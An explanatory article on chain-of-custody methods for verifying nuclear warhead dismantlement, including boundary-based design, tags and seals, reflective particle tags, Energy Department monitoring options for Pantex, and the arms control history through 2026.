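# Chain of custody for nuclear warheads: tags, seals and surveillance from first measurement to dismantlement

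## What must stay true after a warhead has been measured

In nuclear arms control, chain of custody is the continuous record and physical safeguards showing that a warhead is the one inspectors first verified, and that nobody has since swapped, opened or diverted it. It matters when one state has promised to dismantle warheads and another wants to check. In *Warhead Monitoring*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, Rhoades and DeLand (2011) described the aim as tracking every declared warhead, without a break, from deployment to dismantlement. The host is the state that owns the warhead and runs the site. The inspectors act for the other party. An accountable item is any warhead or component that the host must account for under the agreement.

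Checking begins with warhead authentication, the measurement or procedure used to establish that an object is what the host declares. Authentication usually relies on radiation. A warhead contains a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium, weapons-grade plutonium, or both. These metals emit radiation, and although the rest of the warhead partly absorbs and alters it, a detector outside a closed metal container can still pick up a characteristic spectrum, as Barth explained in *Nuclear Weapons* (1999), a briefing for the US Congress.

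A radiation reading describes a warhead only while the detector is running. Workers may not dismantle the warhead until weeks or years later, and they do so out of the inspectors' view. Until then, the inspectors depend on continuity of knowledge, which is their justified belief that what they established at the first measurement is still true. If that continuity lapses, measuring again would restore only part of it. Barth reported that in late 1997 and early 1999, US Energy Department experts tested the leading radiation systems on real weapons and components, and found that they could tell one type of warhead from another and match components to a type. But if a container has been out of sight for a month, a new reading may confirm that it holds a warhead of the right type, and the inspectors still won't know whether it is the one they measured before.

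### From the missile to the component store

A crew removes a warhead from a US land-based missile at the silo, and a military vehicle carries it to the base's maintenance facility. Technicians put it in a storage container, and it goes into a bunker at the base or at one of the military's central depots, where it may sit beside reserve warheads not due for dismantlement. Eventually an Energy Department truck takes it to the Pantex plant near Amarillo, Texas, the only US site that dismantles warheads. It waits there in a storage magazine until its turn comes.

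The US Department of Energy's *Transparency and Verification Options* (1997) describes how a warhead is dismantled and where its parts go. A warhead generally consists of a pit (the fissile core, usually of plutonium), a canned subassembly (a sealed unit containing highly enriched uranium), high explosive, and other non-nuclear parts. The department counts the warhead as fully dismantled once workers have removed the high explosive from the pit. The pit then goes back into storage at Pantex, and the canned subassembly goes to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for disassembly and storage. The chain of custody therefore has to branch, because one container enters the disassembly area and several leave it for different places.

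Where custody should start depends on what the treaty limits. Barth writes that monitoring would ideally begin when the warhead leaves its missile, deployment site or store, and continue without a gap until the components reach storage. The Department of Energy reached a similar view because staff at the dismantlement plant cannot tell from the warhead alone whether it was strategic or tactical, or which type it was. They need information from when the military held it. Later radiation tests slightly weaken the point about types, though a radiation signature identifies a type only if the inspectors already trust a reference for it. Kiernan, Percival and Bratcher (1996), in *Transparency in nuclear warhead dismantlement*, proposed a shorter "limited chain of custody" that starts when the host declares a warhead excess and ends when its fissile material is in storage.

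The shorter chain has much in its favour, because warheads in active service are moved, repaired and rebuilt. In one case that Rhoades and DeLand work through, a deployed warhead needs repair. A stored warhead leaves monitored storage, comes out of its container and goes onto the missile, while the faulty one returns to the base and probably stays outside the monitoring system until the next inspection. That would happen a few times a year. A life extension programme disrupts monitoring far more, because every warhead of a type goes to Pantex, where workers in many cases take it apart and rebuild it with new components. Many months may pass before some of them come back under monitoring. Other warheads never return, because the surveillance programme dismantles some for analysis and flight tests destroy others after their nuclear components have been removed. A treaty covering the whole stockpile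 would need an explanation for each of these absences, whereas one covering only retired warheads awaiting dismantlement should need fewer.

### What custody has to reveal

The simplest failure is diversion, in which an accountable item leaves the declared route and does not come back. Warheads are small enough to hide, and the host has opportunities to remove one during storage or transport by truck. A count will reveal the diversion if the host does not replace the missing item.

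In a substitution, the host replaces the warhead with another object, such as a decoy or an older weapon that it would have scrapped anyway. The number of containers stays the same, so inspectors who only count them will miss the substitution.

In an undeclared opening, the count and the container are right, but someone has opened the container between two checks, so its contents may be different or incomplete. This doesn't necessarily mean cheating. Rhoades and DeLand point out that the host may do its own stocktaking when a site custodian changes or national leaders order it, and that this might break the chain of custody, depending on how much access the stocktakers need.

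The remaining failure is specific to dismantlement, and it is the main reason why checking the end product is not enough. Gerdes, Johnston and Doyle (2001), in *A Proposed Approach for Monitoring Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, observed that the components inspectors see at the end of the process might be surplus parts that were never in a complete warhead, or might come from warheads other than the declared ones. The host could bring a spare pit out of the building, get credit for dismantling a weapon, and keep the weapon. Barth wrote that if the radiation signature of the outgoing components correlates with that of the incoming warhead, inspectors can be confident that the parts came from it. That seems too strong, because the tests matched components to a type of warhead, and a surplus pit of the same type would presumably pass too. In 2001 the United States and Russia both kept secret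 how many warheads they had built, recycled and eliminated, so inspectors would not necessarily know how many spares there were. Gerdes and colleagues concluded that high confidence requires custody of the declared warheads from their arrival at the plant through disassembly, and an account of the resulting parts.

Four safeguards are meant to reveal these failures. A tag is a device or natural feature that identifies one object uniquely and is hard to copy or move. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, uses the word more loosely in *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, where even a serial number or bar code counts. A seal, or tamper-indicating device, records that someone used an opening but is not designed to stop them. A tamper-indicating enclosure is a container, housing or room whose whole surface or interior shows evidence of a breach. Surveillance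 means cameras and other sensors that watch an item or its surroundings while the inspectors are away.

Tags, seals and surveillance are meant to ensure that the host cannot open a container without the inspectors finding out. They do not physically prevent it from doing so, since the host has the keys, the guards and the forklift, and could open any container on the site in an afternoon.

### Why the host keeps the weapon, and why its records are not enough

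No host is likely to let inspectors take a warhead away, or even stand in the room while workers dismantle it, though either would make the inspectors' job easier. Dismantlement sites are among the most sensitive places a nuclear state has. Gerdes and colleagues write that the state must protect its warhead designs there, along with the readiness of its forces and anything that would help an adversary disable or steal a weapon. In 1999, Barth noted that neither the United States nor Russia allowed foreign inspectors to observe disassembly, and that neither seemed likely to in the foreseeable future. When Rhoades and DeLand wrote, the United States also classified the number of warheads at a given place and information about their movements.

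Any device placed on or near a warhead must first pass strict safety and security evaluations. Even a bracket on a container might get in the way of handling or change how crews tie the container down in a truck. The Pantex plant dismantles retired warheads in the same facilities where it maintains the weapons that the United States is keeping, and inspectors have no right to see the maintenance.

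The Department of Energy tried to put rough values on what this costs in confidence. Its study group compared four ways of monitoring Pantex:

| What inspectors could monitor | Confidence without exchange of restricted weapons data | Confidence with it | Cost to prepare for and host the first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage areas, and custody to and from the gate of the dismantlement area | Low | Moderate | $2.5 million |
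| The same, plus permanent monitoring of everything entering or leaving a segregated dismantlement area | Moderate | High | $12 million |
| Storage areas and gate, plus custody up to the doors of the disassembly rooms | Moderate | Moderate to high | $6.5 million |
| Storage areas and gate, plus direct or remote observation of the disassembly | Moderate | High | $6.5 million |

These are judgements, and the study group asked for a more quantitative analysis. The second column shows that without an exchange of restricted weapons data, even observing the disassembly earned no more than moderate confidence. Governments have not been willing to make that exchange. In 1995 the United States proposed an agreement on sharing classified stockpile information, but Russia rejected it.

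Inspectors cannot just use the host's own tracking system, even though a nuclear state tracks its warheads closely with ledgers, guards, alarms and seals. *Tagging and fissile material verification concepts for nuclear warhead dismantlement* (1990), from Argonne National Laboratory, treated treaty tags and seals as an "overlay" on this existing chain of custody, and Gerdes and colleagues argued that the two systems have to stay separate.

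They argue in part that the host's domestic records hold far more detail than it could give a foreign government, and that US law forbids the disclosure. Domestic security is meant to keep outsiders out and conceal how weapons work, whereas a treaty system has to show outsiders enough to convince them. Making one system do both jobs would be slow and expensive, and might weaken the protection of the weapons.

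A willing host could perhaps overcome all of that, but the problem of trust would remain. Inside a national system, staff generally accept what the manufacturer or the previous custodian tells them about a weapon. An inspector cannot, because the previous custodian is the party whose honesty is in question. A complete but false ledger would look the same to the inspector as a complete and accurate one. Treaty evidence therefore has to come from measurements and devices that the inspectors have some independent way to check, even when the host supplies the equipment.

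The two systems also differ in how much error is acceptable. For a national security force, losing track of one warhead even briefly is a catastrophe. Gerdes and colleagues thought a treaty could tolerate temporary doubt about a few warheads. If the two sides could not agree on what had happened to a warhead, the host would lose the credit for dismantling it and the rest of the work would continue. They added that this might be too lenient for a later treaty between much smaller arsenals, where uncertainty about even a few weapons could be critical.

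### Helsinki and after

The early strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, START I and START II, did not raise these problems because they dealt with delivery systems (the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry warheads). When the US Senate approved START I in October 1992, it attached a condition, introduced by Senator Joe Biden, that future strategic agreements include measures to monitor warheads specifically. A joint US–Russian working group discussed how to do this in 1994 and 1995, until Russian officials broke off the talks, citing a need for internal reviews.

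Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin revived the idea at Helsinki on 21 March 1997. Their *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997, in the Public Papers of the Presidents) outlined a START III treaty that would cut each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007 and include measures for the transparency of warhead inventories and "the destruction of strategic nuclear warheads". Negotiations were to begin once START II entered into force, but it never did, and the two governments never concluded START III.

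The laboratories went ahead without a treaty. The Energy Department began a programme with Russian weapons laboratories in 1996, and by mid-1999 the programme had 36 signed contracts. The department's own spending on warhead and fissile material transparency was $6.5 million to $12.5 million a year in the late 1990s. Los Alamos National Laboratory built two prototype custody systems, one for dismantlement and one for storage. It demonstrated the dismantlement system at the Nevada Test Site in spring 1999 and both systems at Pantex that November.

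Some analysts of the time thought the technology was ready and the only obstacles were political. Twelve years later, Rhoades and DeLand were less sure. Policymakers had still not agreed on what "warhead monitoring" or a "warhead chain of custody" meant, so engineers were designing for requirements that nobody had stated. New START, which entered into force in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, but neither it nor any other treaty has tracked warheads to dismantlement.

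New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to respect the treaty's limits for another six months, with no verification or agreed definitions. US officials denied there was a deal, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. By late September neither side had shown signs of deploying extra warheads.

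On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks, Reuters reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual position that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which may be an opening. But the day after the summit Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that a formal dialogue would begin, either with Washington alone or among the three, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). In December Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises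 on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States was still not negotiating with either country.

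## Dividing the route into boundaries

Engineers can work out how to design a custody system even before a treaty specifies one. In 2023 Krementz, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Boundary-Based Approach to Chain of Custody*, described a method that a US–UK working group had developed, drawing mainly on staff from the two countries' nuclear laboratories. A boundary is a physical or monitored perimeter around an item, and the host has to explain every movement across it. The method has five steps:

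1. Identify what the treaty and the site require of the custody system.
2. Identify the processes of interest, meaning the operations during which custody has to hold.
3. Assign each process to a category, according to what happens to the warhead.
4. Identify the boundaries around the warhead during each process.
5. Assign measures, such as seals, cameras or an inspector's line of sight, to those boundaries.

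Both sides contribute requirements. The host wants to protect its secrets, follow its safety rules and keep the plant running, and it may already have a list of allowed or banned technologies for the site. Inspectors want to detect anyone accessing, moving or modifying a warhead without authorisation, or tampering with the inspectors' equipment. They may also ask to check that the building matches its declared design. Rhoades and DeLand wanted the US government to start in much the same way, by deciding which operations and facilities were off limits, which inspectors might monitor from outside, and which they might enter.

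Krementz and colleagues warn that errors in the first two steps grow in the later ones. For instance, if the designers leave out a corridor where containers wait for an hour, nobody will think to put a boundary around it. In their case studies, they found that finishing the map of the process before discussing any measures helped to prevent confusion.

### Static, transit and dynamic processes

In a static process, such as storage, the warhead's location, container and components all stay the same. In a transit process, the host moves the warhead in its closed container from one room or building to another. In a dynamic process, the host changes the warhead or its container within one location. The host may open or replace the container, remove non-nuclear parts, or remove the plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

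Boundaries come in the same three types. A static boundary is fixed in place, like a locked room, a fence with a gate, or a corridor with guards at its exits. It hinders people from reaching the warhead or removing it. A transit boundary, such as a container or a truck, travels with the warhead. It controls access to the warhead but not where the warhead goes, so an intact seal on a container is no evidence that the container stayed on its declared route. To confirm the route, inspectors need something else, such as an escort or a check at both ends of the journey.

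A dynamic boundary is a monitored line that people and tools may cross. It might consist of cameras, a laser curtain or a portal monitor (sensors at a doorway that detect what passes through, usually by its radiation), with or without walls. It makes an undeclared crossing likely to show up in the record, but does not physically stop anyone.

Custody is easiest to maintain in storage because the inspectors can use the container, the room and the building as boundaries together. They also need very little access to areas where sensitive work goes on. During a move they have only the container, perhaps inside a sealed vehicle. Once workers open the container, that boundary is gone too, and the inspectors and the monitoring equipment will probably have to stay outside the room.

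Inspectors can still monitor what passes through the door. A portal monitor can distinguish nuclear from non-nuclear items, and a camera on a room's only exit can record the number and size of containers. In 2011, a US–UK exercise with a simulated nuclear object used a boundary of this kind around the disassembly area. *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (Tanner, Benz and colleagues, 2014) reports that the participants agreed that the approach was effective but that the individual technologies needed more development.

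### A worked route

The table follows a warhead through a hypothetical plant with one storage room for warheads, one disassembly cell and one store for components. Inspectors have already authenticated the warhead and put a tag and a seal on its container. When inspectors apply a measure, they also record its starting condition, for example by photographing a seal, so that they can compare its later condition with the record.

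| Step | Boundary | Measure applied | Measure checked | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Storage (static) | Container, inside a locked room | Seal and camera on the room's door | Door seal and camera record at each visit, with a sample of container tags and seals | Diversion, substitution or undeclared opening |
| 2. Leaving storage (start of transit) | Container | New seal on the door, to protect the warheads still inside | Old door seal, camera record, and this container's tag and seal | Substitution or opening since the last visit |
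| 3. Drive to the disassembly building (transit) | Container, inside a closed truck | Seal on the truck, with inspectors following | Truck seal, then container tag and seal | Substitution or opening on the way |
| 4. Preparing the cell (static) | Walls, floor, ceiling and door of the cell | Portal monitor and camera at the door | The empty cell, by a search for hidden parts and exits | Spare components already inside, or a second way out |
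| 5. Disassembly (dynamic) | Monitored doorway | Continuous recording of every crossing | Container tag and seal at the door, before the inspectors remove the seal | Last-minute substitution, or a nuclear component leaving with tools or scrap |
| 6. Components leave (dynamic, then transit) | Monitored doorway, then new containers | Tag and seal on each component container | Door record, radiation from each container, and the empty cell again | A component missing, left behind or declared as non-nuclear |
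| 7. Component storage (transit, then static) | New containers, then a locked room | Seal and camera on the room's door | Component tags and seals on arrival and at later visits | Diversion or substitution of a component |

Between steps 4 and 5, the boundary changes from the container to the cell. The inspectors cannot follow the container into the cell, so they remove its seal at the door. The portal monitor and camera must already be working by then. Otherwise, there will be a period when the container is unsealed and the cell is unmonitored, and the inspectors will not be able to reconstruct what happened.

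Suppose the host tries to hand over a surplus pit of the same type in place of the warhead's own. The radiation reading in step 6 might not reveal the exchange. The host needs a surplus pit inside the cell and a way to get the original out. If it carries either one through the doorway, the portal monitor should detect it. But if there is a concealed cavity under the floor, the host can hide the surplus pit there beforehand, and workers can swap it for the original. The door record will then look normal, since one warhead went in and one pit came out. Detecting this substitution therefore depends entirely on the two searches of the cell, and a better camera on the door would not help.

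Real routes are more complicated. At Pantex, a warhead may pass back and forth between several disassembly rooms, with waits in between, and the sequence differs for each type of warhead. Designers would have to repeat steps 3 to 6 for each room and treat each wait as another static process.

Krementz and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary "plant within a plant", a disassembly area separated from the rest of a weapons plant by physical or virtual boundaries. They assumed that the facility handled only monitored dismantlement and that inspectors could not enter the disassembly rooms, and they left normal production work out of the study. They found that diagrams of the layers of containment at each step helped them compare options, although newcomers needed the symbols explained first. The exercise tested whether the method was useful for planning, not how often a custody system designed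 this way would detect cheating.

### The Energy Department's four options

In 1997 the Department of Energy compared four ways of monitoring Pantex, which differ mainly in where they put the boundary. Under the least intrusive option, inspectors would check containers in storage and watch trucks being loaded and unloaded, but they would lose sight of a warhead at the gate of the dismantlement area and see only components come back.

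If permanent portals surrounded a segregated part of the dismantlement area, inspectors would search that part once at the start and could then examine everything and everyone going in or out. Portal monitoring limited intrusion under earlier treaties because a missile fits only in a very large truck or a rail car, but some warhead components would fit in a glove compartment or under a coat. Searching for objects that small around the whole dismantlement area would have exposed work on weapons the United States was keeping, so the study group considered portals only for a segregated section, with up to four dismantlement cells and 11 bays for mechanical disassembly.

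If custody instead ran to the door of the disassembly room, inspectors would search the room before and after the work and measure the containers that came out. The most intrusive option is to observe the disassembly in person or by camera, but the study is inconsistent about what else this option would include. In the summary, the department added observation to monitoring of the storage areas and gate, but in the detailed chapters it added observation to custody all the way to the rooms and dropped the search beforehand as unnecessary.

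The study group rated what each option would demand of the host. These are its ratings for monitoring without an exchange of restricted weapons data:

| Option | Ease of getting Russia to agree | Risk of disclosing secrets by accident | Disruption of other work | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, and custody to the gate | High | Low | Low | 1 year |
| Permanent portals around a segregated area | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate | 2 years |
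| Custody to the disassembly rooms | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | 1.5 years |
| Observation of disassembly | Low | High | High | 2 years |

These ratings give little reason to choose observation without an exchange of restricted data. Custody to the rooms was rated as giving the same confidence for the same initial cost, and it rated better on everything else in the table. Even with an exchange, observation was rated no higher for confidence than the permanent portals, which put fewer secrets at risk and caused less disruption. The portals would cost more, including $5.5 million a year for the resident inspectors. But three-point ratings are crude, and in the text the study group still described observation as giving the highest confidence.

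Permanent portals scored badly on negotiability because inspectors would have to live at the site. Russia had accepted resident inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and an agreement to sell uranium to the United States. But those negotiations were hard, and the department expected Russia to reject them at its dismantlement plants.

"Intrusiveness" covers several burdens. In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) consider how close the inspectors get to a warhead, how sensitive the data are, what the measure costs the host and how complex the technology is. They also ask who collects the data and whether inspectors receive them immediately or at intervals. In the foreword, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiations on New START, adds that any measure has to be reciprocal, so the US Air Force and Navy would have to accept whatever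 the United States wanted to do at Russian bases.

Pomper and colleagues would draw a far larger boundary, a "closed system" around all of a state's warhead operations, with a set process for warheads to enter and leave. Most of the sensors would go on buildings and on the equipment used to move and secure warheads. Inspectors could then compare the sensor data with a "passport" of each warhead's declared movements. A closed system would probably suit warheads in active service better than a boundary around one plant, since a warhead could go for repair without leaving the system. It would also give the host many more places to cheat. The cheating scenarios the group examined include making undeclared warheads and operating them inside the system.

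### Three sets of equipment

The boundary method leaves the choice of devices until last, but an earlier project started with the available equipment. In the 2015 fiscal year, Savannah River National Laboratory led specialists from four other US laboratories, the Pantex plant, the National Nuclear Security Administration (the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads) and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. *Mapping and Evaluation of Technologies for Maintaining Chain of Custody* (Weeks, Poland and Krementz, 2016) describes how the team designed monitoring for the same imaginary dismantlement three times. The team first used only equipment approved for START and New START, then anything that could be used in the field at the time, and finally anything it expected to be ready for field use within five years.

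For each case the team tried to balance the needs of verification against cost, disruption and the difficulty of getting equipment certified for use near weapons. It then assessed the design against criteria it developed with advice from other interested groups. The team used the strengths, weaknesses and gaps it found to improve the next design, and the National Nuclear Security Administration used the weaknesses and gaps to help decide which technologies to develop.

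The equipment used for New START inspections would not have been enough to maintain chain of custody. *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes how inspectors checked the number of warheads on a missile. The host covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the bumps under the covers. If the host had not declared one of the bumps as a warhead, it could ask the inspectors to confirm with a neutron detector that the object was not nuclear. For chain of custody, inspectors instead have to establish that an object is a warhead and then track that particular warhead for months. Defense Department officials told GAO that a successor treaty would need additional techniques and more advanced technology for warheads that are not deployed.

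Progress since the 2015 project seems to have been slow. Sandia National Laboratories' *End to End Warhead Monitoring* (2013) gave 2016 as the target for having custody technology ready for field demonstrations along the whole route, from the first measurement through storage, maintenance and transport to dismantlement. Yet in 2023, according to the security news site HSToday, officials told the auditors that the more intrusive technologies, such as devices for measuring a weapon's radiation signature, might need another five to ten years of development. These may not be the devices that the Savannah River team had expected within five years. Funding may be part of the reason for the slow progress. The National Nuclear Security Administration's research office cut its spending on arms control verification projects from $9.1 million in 2018 to nothing in 2020, then raised it to $18.3 million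 in 2022.

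## Tags: proving that it is the same object

At almost every step of the route through the plant, inspectors compare a container's tag with an earlier record of it. A match is good evidence that the container is the same one only if the tag is hard to copy and hard to move. Otherwise, the host could put a duplicate on a different container, or take off the genuine tag and attach it to something else.

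How hard a tag must be to defeat depends on who is trying and how long they have. Tolk thought that for some systems an adversary might spend several million dollars per tag (*Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, Sandia, 1992). A fairly simple tag will do if the object is under constant, reliable supervision. But a warhead container may sit for years in the host's own bunker, where the host could study the tag the whole time.

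A painted serial number meets neither requirement. Anyone can paint the same number on another container, and if the number is on a metal plate, someone can unscrew the plate and move it. A barcode has the same weaknesses because it is only a machine-readable number. An ordinary radio tag is a chip that transmits a stored number when a reader prompts it. Someone can record that number and program it into another chip, or prise off the original and move it. Cryptography can make a chip much harder to copy, but it doesn't stop anyone from moving the chip. The host also may not want a radio transmitter near a warhead. Numbers are still useful for finding the right record quickly, so more secure tags usually carry one.

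### Serial numbers in New START

New START still relied on serial numbers, called "unique identifiers". Each missile and heavy bomber had its own. The United States and Russia also copied a missile's identifier onto its container and, once the missile was deployed, onto or near its launcher. Inspectors had the right to read the identifier from a spot the host's escort chose.

In November 2013 the two delegations were still discussing how to put a submarine missile's identifier "directly on" its launcher, according to the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* (2013). Canisters caused a similar difficulty under START I. Under the United States Department of State's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*, inspectors read the identifiers of some mobile missiles from the launch canister. They could read the identifier on the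 missile itself only if it was visible without opening the canister, or if the host took the missile out to eliminate it.

For missiles and bombers, identifying numbers seem to have been good enough. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of the verification systems under START, New START and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The identifiers explain only part of this record, since those treaties also relied on satellites and inspections, and missiles are hard to hide.

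New START's identifiers did not identify warheads, so if a crew replaced one warhead on a missile with another, the missile's identifier stayed the same. Because the treaty limited how many warheads were deployed, inspectors did not need to know which ones they were. The treaty counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many weapons it carried (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*). *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) explains that past treaties concentrated on delivery systems because missiles and bombers were a good proxy for a state's ability to strike, and because nobody had a good way to verify the dismantlement of warheads without leaking their designs.

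### A tag made of random particles

Tolk credits a Sandia colleague, Don Bauder, with four principles of copying. Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design, as counterfeiters in Hong Kong had shown with the holograms on credit cards. Any surface feature can be duplicated, at least at the magnifications practical for field use. Any two-dimensional pattern can also be duplicated, however complicated it is. Randomly produced patterns with more than two dimensions are the hardest to copy.

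Sandia's reflective particle tag follows from the last principle. Inspectors use it like this:

1. They mix flakes of hematite, a shiny iron ore, into a clear resin and spread the mixture on the container. The resin hardens and holds each flake at a random position and angle.
2. They photograph the tag under one light at a time, from set directions. Only the flakes facing the right way reflect light into the camera, so each light produces a different pattern of bright spots. These photographs are the reference images.
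3. At a later visit, they line the reader up with marks on the tag, to within about a millimetre, and take the same photographs again.
4. Software aligns each new image with the reference image for the same light and calculates how well they agree.
5. They examine the tag under a hand-held microscope, to check that the reflections come from real flakes and that nobody has cut or lifted the resin.

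In early versions, inspectors compared instant prints by eye. Tolk wrote that the prints looked like photographs of a starry sky, and that experienced operators matched them very reliably. But they could not always tell whether one "constellation" had shifted slightly, as it might in a careful forgery, and this is one reason to use software.

A forger would have to place thousands of flakes accurately and at the right tilt. Tolk knew of no practical process that could copy a properly designed tag, though this was the judgement of the laboratory that developed the tag.

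The resin is meant to stop the host from moving the tag. It has to grip the surface so well that the tag breaks into small pieces when someone tries to peel it off. Merkle, Horak and colleagues (2010), in *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, tested a new two-part epoxy by pulling samples off several materials. Most samples broke inside the tag material rather than coming away from the surface. On painted steel at −50°C, however, the paint gave way first. A tag that comes off with paint attached might stay intact, so inspectors would have to prepare the surface carefully.

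The original reader has to dock with a frame around the tag, and some facility owners do not allow that contact. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues built a reader that works from about 10 cm away (*Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*, 2014). Because the operator's hand moves, it can measure a flake's tilt only to within about 6 degrees, compared with 1.7 degrees for the docked version, but it records about 12 times as many flakes at higher resolution. By the team's own rough estimate, its images are at least as distinctive as those from the docked reader.

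### Fingerprints already in the object

A tag is hardest to transfer to another object when it is part of the original. Tolk suggested making containers with a random pattern running through the wall material, which would be virtually impossible to transfer. But this may not be practical if the inspected country makes the containers or if they already exist. Both are likely with warheads. Inspectors would then have to use whatever irregularities the manufacturing process left.

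DeVolpi, of Argonne National Laboratory, described two ways to record the texture of surfaces, joints, welds and fasteners. A scanning electron microscope can map their relief at micrometre scale. A cheaper method is to take a plastic cast of a small area and compare it with a cast taken later. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, suggested identifying a metal enclosure by its welds, using a probe that induces small electric currents in the metal.

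Acoustic resonance can provide a fingerprint of a whole container. An inspector holds a small vibrating device against the container, sweeps through a range of frequencies and records which ones make it vibrate most strongly. Those frequencies depend on the container's shape, stiffness and mass. Two containers built from the same drawings differ slightly in wall thickness and in their welds, so they should ring slightly differently. Temperature, the tightness of the lid and the cradle under the container also affect the result, so the inspectors would first need to measure how much one container's readings vary. If the vibrations reach the contents, the host may worry that the record contains information about the warhead.

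These methods leave nothing behind, so the host's safety staff don't have to approve a bracket, glue or battery for years of storage next to explosives. The host only has to accept a brief reading, although taking a cast or an acoustic measurement still means touching the container.

Surface texture may be easier to forge than a particle tag, since Bauder's second principle is that any surface feature can be copied. A host that makes its own containers is also in a good position to try. Ordinary handling will scratch and dent the surface, so inspectors have to allow for some change, and a forger can exploit that allowance. A fingerprint of the container identifies only the container, so inspectors still need a seal to know that the warhead has stayed inside.

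### How likely is a false match?

Suppose a reader converts each tag into 256 bits, and the inspectors accept a tag if no more than 64 bits differ from the reference. If the host substitutes an unrelated tag, each bit has an even chance of differing, so on average 128 will differ. The chance that the substitute passes is

$$P(\text{false match})=\frac{1}{2^{256}}\sum_{k=0}^{64}\binom{256}{k}\approx 2.4\times10^{-16}$$

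or about one in 4 quadrillion.

A genuine tag will not produce exactly the same bits twice either, because of dust, wear and small errors in alignment. If each bit has a 10% chance of changing, about 26 will differ on average. The inspectors will wrongly reject the tag if 65 or more differ:

$$P(\text{false rejection})=\sum_{k=65}^{256}\binom{256}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{256-k}\approx 1.5\times10^{-12}$$

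or about one in 670 billion.

These numbers are so small partly because the assumptions are generous. If the noise rises from 10% to 20%, the inspectors will reject about 2% of genuine tags, which would mean regular false alarms in a store of several hundred warheads. The calculation also treats the bits as independent. If each large flake affected four neighbouring bits, so that those four always agreed, the reading would have only 64 independent parts, and the chance that a random substitute passes would rise to about one in 26,000.

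More importantly, neither probability measures resistance to deliberate copying. A forger tries to reproduce the genuine pattern rather than picking a tag at random. With this threshold, a forger whose copies get each bit right 80% of the time would pass about 98% of the time. How hard it is to reach 80% depends on the materials and the forger's tools, which the binomial formula does not take into account.

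Real particle-tag readers compare features in images, but they can make the same two errors. *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication* (Gonzales, Wang and colleagues, 2009) used 4,932 images of 244 tags, each taken under one of four lights, and compared one image of each tag with the whole collection. For each pair, the software looked for a single shift, rotation and change of scale to align the two images, then calculated what share of the image's features fitted.

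For the 1,005 pairs that should have matched, the average score was 45% and the lowest was 3.28%, because some images were out of focus. The highest score among the pairs that should not have matched was 0.46%, so any threshold between 0.46% and 3.28% would have sorted every pair correctly. The team then limited how far the software could shift, rotate or rescale an image. All 1,005 genuine pairs still passed and no false pair did. The team also found that changing the light altered the pattern as much as changing the tag, so a forger has to reproduce the flakes' angles as well as their positions.

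The results table covers about 1.19 million pairs, roughly 10,000 fewer than the number of comparisons stated in the text, and the paper does not explain the gap. With no false match in that many trials, the true rate is probably below about 2.5 in a million. This bound assumes that the trials were independent, but they all came from the same 244 tags. The test is strong evidence that two random tags will not be confused, but it is far too small to confirm a probability like one in 4 quadrillion.

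Later tests were smaller and closer to field use:

| Test | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle and colleagues | 1,543 readings of three tags, repositioning the camera each time | 86% of readings worked, and all of those matched; in the other 14% the system failed |
| Smartt and colleagues | 24 image comparisons on two tags with the non-contact reader | Scores of 7.9% to 35.6%, against a pass mark of 5%; different tags scored close to zero |

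In 73% of the failures that Merkle and colleagues recorded, the cause was that the software could not read the printed label identifying the tag, not a problem with the particles. Smartt and colleagues chose their pass mark arbitrarily, and the lowest score from a genuine tag was not far above it, so a dirtier tag might have failed.

No skilled forger tried to fool the system in any of these tests. Gonzales and colleagues warned that their software could not detect if someone had changed a small area of a tag, and they planned to look for such changes by subtracting one image from the other. Smartt and colleagues wrote that no formal method gives an absolute value for the system's security, because that security depends partly on how hard it would be for an adversary to replicate a tag.

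### The buddy tag

Some hosts may refuse any attachment to a warhead or its container. Jordan set out their likely objections in *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem* (1991). A tag might interfere with the weapon or help an enemy target it. If each tag belongs to one weapon, inspectors can also recognise that weapon at different sites. Seeing it repeatedly at a repair facility, for instance, might tell them something about its reliability.

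Sandia's answer was the buddy tag, a token about the size of a briefcase that the host keeps near a weapon but doesn't attach to it. The original design was for missiles, and DeLand and colleagues, from Sandia and Princeton University, later adapted it to warheads. The inspecting side issues one tag for each warhead the host has declared. When a warhead moves to another site, one of these tags must go with it, but it can be any of them.

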